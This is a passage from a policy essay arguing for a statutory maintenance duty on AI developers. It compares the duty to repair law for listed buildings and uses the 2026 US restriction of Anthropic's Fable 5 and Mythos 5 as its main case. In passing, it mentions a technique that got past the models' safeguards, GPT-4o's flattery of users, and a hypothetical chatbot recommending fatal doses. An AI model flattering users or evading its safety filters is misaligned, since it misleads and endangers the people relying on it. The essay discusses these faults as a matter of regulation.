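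Anthropic called the order disproportionate but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It would be reasonable to hold the company to that position. A maintenance law could provide such a process, and the US still lacks a public one. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework the administration has since developed for frontier models was still unpublished in October.

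### Was repair a condition of return?

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

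In between, Anthropic had made a repair, working with the government to train a new filter to catch the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards. Officials had told the company they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

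The formal terms, set out in a letter of 30 June from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, were different. Reuters saw the letter and reported its contents in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The filter does not appear in any of the quoted terms, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

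Repair was therefore probably necessary in practice, but the terms Reuters quoted were promises about future maintenance. The US government had created something close to a maintenance duty for a single company by sending it a letter. The penalty was shutdown, and the quoted terms did not define a fault or set a test or deadline.

Anthropic's account also casts doubt on whether the fault justified a shutdown. The company says that eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the fault down, but if the claim is right, the order removed a capability that people could still get elsewhere. The repair also introduced a new filter that flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

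### Restricting a model without cutting off its users

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government over the shutdown. In its complaint, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). "Existential" is hard to accept because the model had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models were still running. But Legion could not have known that the outage would last less than three weeks.

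The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models, so an order meant to improve safety interrupted a safety test. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access stunted allies' cyber capabilities. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European AI.

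Suddenly withdrawing a model would do more harm to people who had relied on it for longer. A hospital that has used a model to sort referrals for a year will have trained its staff to use it and checked its results. If the model is withdrawn without notice, the hospital must go back to sorting by hand or use a replacement that nobody there has tested.

A regulator can usually avoid this by restricting only the dangerous function. Fable 5 already passed blocked cybersecurity requests to an older model. The government could have ordered Anthropic to pass on all cybersecurity requests until it had a better filter, while people went on using Fable for essays and spreadsheets. Limiting access to vetted users is a stronger measure, and it worked as a stage in Mythos 5's return. But a developer has to be able to apply the limit. The June order was aimed only at foreign nationals, but it also shut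 out Americans because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

Rollback is quick and leaves users with a working system, but it would have done little in June, because Anthropic found that the older Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Rollback would work better for a problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

Notice periods suit ordinary retirements and faults that are serious but not urgent. If a chatbot is recommending fatal doses, the fix should not wait for a six-month notice period to end. The regulator can order the developer to block questions about medicines immediately and still require proper notice before the rest of the service closes.

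A drafter could put the order of preference into the statute: "The regulator may order a developer to restrict a function of a covered system, limit who may use the system, or withdraw it. The regulator must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. The order must state the fault and the test that a repaired system must pass, and the regulator must lift the order within three working days of the system passing."

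Under that clause, Anthropic would have known from the first evening what it had to achieve. It could have trained a filter, as it did, or found something better. The clause would need an exception for secrecy, since publishing the details of a bypass would help people use it. The regulator could still give those details to the developer.

### Who pays to repair old buildings

A council may have to pay for urgent works itself if the owner successfully pleads hardship. The rule is humane, but it makes the power weakest against owners who cannot pay, whose buildings often need the works most. A council with little money therefore has a reason not to carry out the works. Historic England can offset this by offering grants to underwrite a council's enforcement action.

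VAT on repairs adds £20,000 to a private owner's bill for a £100,000 roof. Until October 2012, approved alterations to a listed home were free of VAT but repairs were not, so the tax gave owners an incentive to alter a building instead of repairing it.

Grants fill only a small part of the gap. In 2024/25 Historic England gave £7.4 million to 123 entries on its at-risk register, or roughly one in 40, at an average of about £60,000 each. The total was down from £8.96 million in 2019, before allowing for inflation. Historic Houses expects the repair of Blenheim Palace's roof alone to cost £12 million. In October 2026 the government announced over £41 million in other public funding for 74 sites, according to DCMS's *Major drive to restore churches and revitalise heritage buildings* (2026).

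Historic Houses, an association of owners campaigning for a tax rebate, estimates the maintenance backlog at £2 billion, but its report doesn't define which buildings the figure covers. Even half that would be far larger than the grants. The rebate would refund VAT on repairs to listed buildings that open to the public for at least 28 days a year, and the association calculates that it would leave the Treasury £7 million a year better off.

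Ministers have recently moved in the opposite direction. They ended a scheme that refunded VAT on repairs to listed places of worship and replaced it with a £90 million fund, spread over four years and aimed at poorer areas. The heritage minister, Baroness Twycross, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that 80% of respondents to an evaluation of the old scheme said they would have done the repairs anyway. Only 15% said they would have done them at the same time and in the same way. If the 15% are part of the 80%, about two-thirds of respondents would have repaired later or differently without the refund. Twycross treated the 80% as evidence of waste, but the main benefit of subsidising repairs to a leaking roof may be that they happen sooner.

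### Who would pay for old models and small developers

The public helps pay for the upkeep of old buildings partly because it wants to keep them. It has no such reason to subsidise an old chatbot, and the developer has been earning money from it. The developer should therefore pay for maintenance for as long as it offers the service. The developer of a hosted model needs no hardship exemption, since it can always close the service.

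Customers who need an old model for longer could pay to keep it. In 2014 the British government paid Microsoft about £5.5 million for another year of security fixes for Windows XP and other old products across the public sector. A hospital could make a similar agreement with an AI developer, preferably before it came to depend on the model. The payment should cover extra time, not safety repairs that the duty already requires.

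A developer might also run out of money before it could retire a model properly. The law could make large developers set aside enough money to run and patch each widely used system for six months, just as mining companies put up bonds to pay for restoring their sites.

Small developers have a different problem, because much of the cost of maintenance does not depend on the number of users. If testing, monitoring and audits cost £3 million a year, a developer with 2 million users can cover that with £1.50 from each. One with 20,000 users would need £150 from each. A threshold based on user numbers would exempt most small developers, but not one whose triage tool the regulator had designated individually. The regulator could help by supplying ready-made test questions and paying for the first audit, using money from a levy on the largest developers. A small company that builds on somebody else's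 model should also get the original developer's patches free.

### When retiring a model is cheaper than maintaining it

A developer deciding whether to keep an old chatbot will compare the cost of maintaining it with the profit it would lose by closing it. Many users will simply move to its newer model, so closing the old one may lose very little. Retirement is cheaper when:

F > n × m × (1 − s)

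F is the yearly cost of the duty, n is the number of users, m is the yearly profit per user before that cost, and s is the share of users who would move to the newer model and bring in the same profit.

Suppose 200,000 people still pay £200 a year for the old chatbot and each costs £120 a year to serve, leaving £80. Suppose also that 90% would switch to the developer's new chatbot if the old one were retired, and that the duty costs £3 million a year. Retiring the old model would lose the developer £1.6 million a year (200,000 × £80 × 0.1) and save it £3 million, leaving it £1.4 million a year better off. With more than 375,000 users, the developer would do better to keep the model. The same is true if only 70% of the 200,000 would switch, because retiring it would then lose £4.8 million a year.

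These numbers are invented, but the pattern is probably realistic. A developer with a good replacement will have little reason to maintain an old model for a small group of loyal users. If the developer would have spent only £1 million a year on upkeep without the law, the duty causes the retirement. That may be acceptable for a model its developer was neglecting, but it is a real loss to the people using it.

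Notice reduces that cost. Suppose abrupt closure costs each user £20 in lost work, and six months' notice cuts this to £5. The notice saves the 200,000 users £3 million. The developer spends another £1.5 million on maintenance but keeps £0.8 million of profit it would otherwise have lost, so its net cost is £0.7 million. Notice is clearly worthwhile in this example, but the developer has no financial reason to give it because the £3 million goes to users. The law should therefore require notice instead of leaving it to the developer's own policy.

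### Incentives to neglect, retire early and hide faults

Owners sometimes demolish a building before the law can protect it. Over the August bank holiday weekend in 1980, the owner of the Firestone factory in west London knocked down its Art Deco front just before the government was due to list it. Better evidence comes from American forests, where a landowner can lose the right to fell timber if an endangered woodpecker moves in. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to fell the trees, and to do so when they were young.

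If a maintenance law were announced a year before it took effect, AI developers could similarly retire their old models just before the deadline. The rules on notice and safe withdrawal should therefore take effect before the rest of the duty.

An owner may also neglect a listed building until repair looks hopeless, then ask to demolish it. Under long-standing English planning policy, councils should disregard a building's poor condition when there is evidence of deliberate neglect. A developer might likewise skip small patches for two years, then argue that the model is now too expensive to fix and must be shut down at once. The regulator should then be able to refuse to shorten the notice period, while ordering the developer to restrict whatever is dangerous.

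Thresholds can also encourage firms to stay below them. Many French labour rules begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of firms just below that size. An AI developer near a user threshold might likewise cap sign-ups. A duty that grew in steps, from keeping records to yearly audits and then to six-monthly ones, would give developers less reason to stay just under any one threshold.

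Hiding faults is the most serious of these problems, because a maintenance duty depends on developers looking for them. The EU's planned investigations follow incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed. If disclosure mainly brings an investigation, a less candid company will search its transcripts less carefully.

A fine also has to be large enough to make up for the chance that the developer escapes it. If delaying a repair saves a developer £2 million and the regulator has a one in four chance of finding out, any fine below £8 million leaves the developer better off on average. The law should set a much lower penalty for a developer that finds a fault, reports it promptly and repairs it on time.

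Some evidence suggests that leniency of this kind can work. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance, although companies that volunteer may already be more conscientious. For AI, the leniency should cover only the penalty for the fault itself. The developer should still have to repair the fault by the deadline and compensate anyone it harmed.
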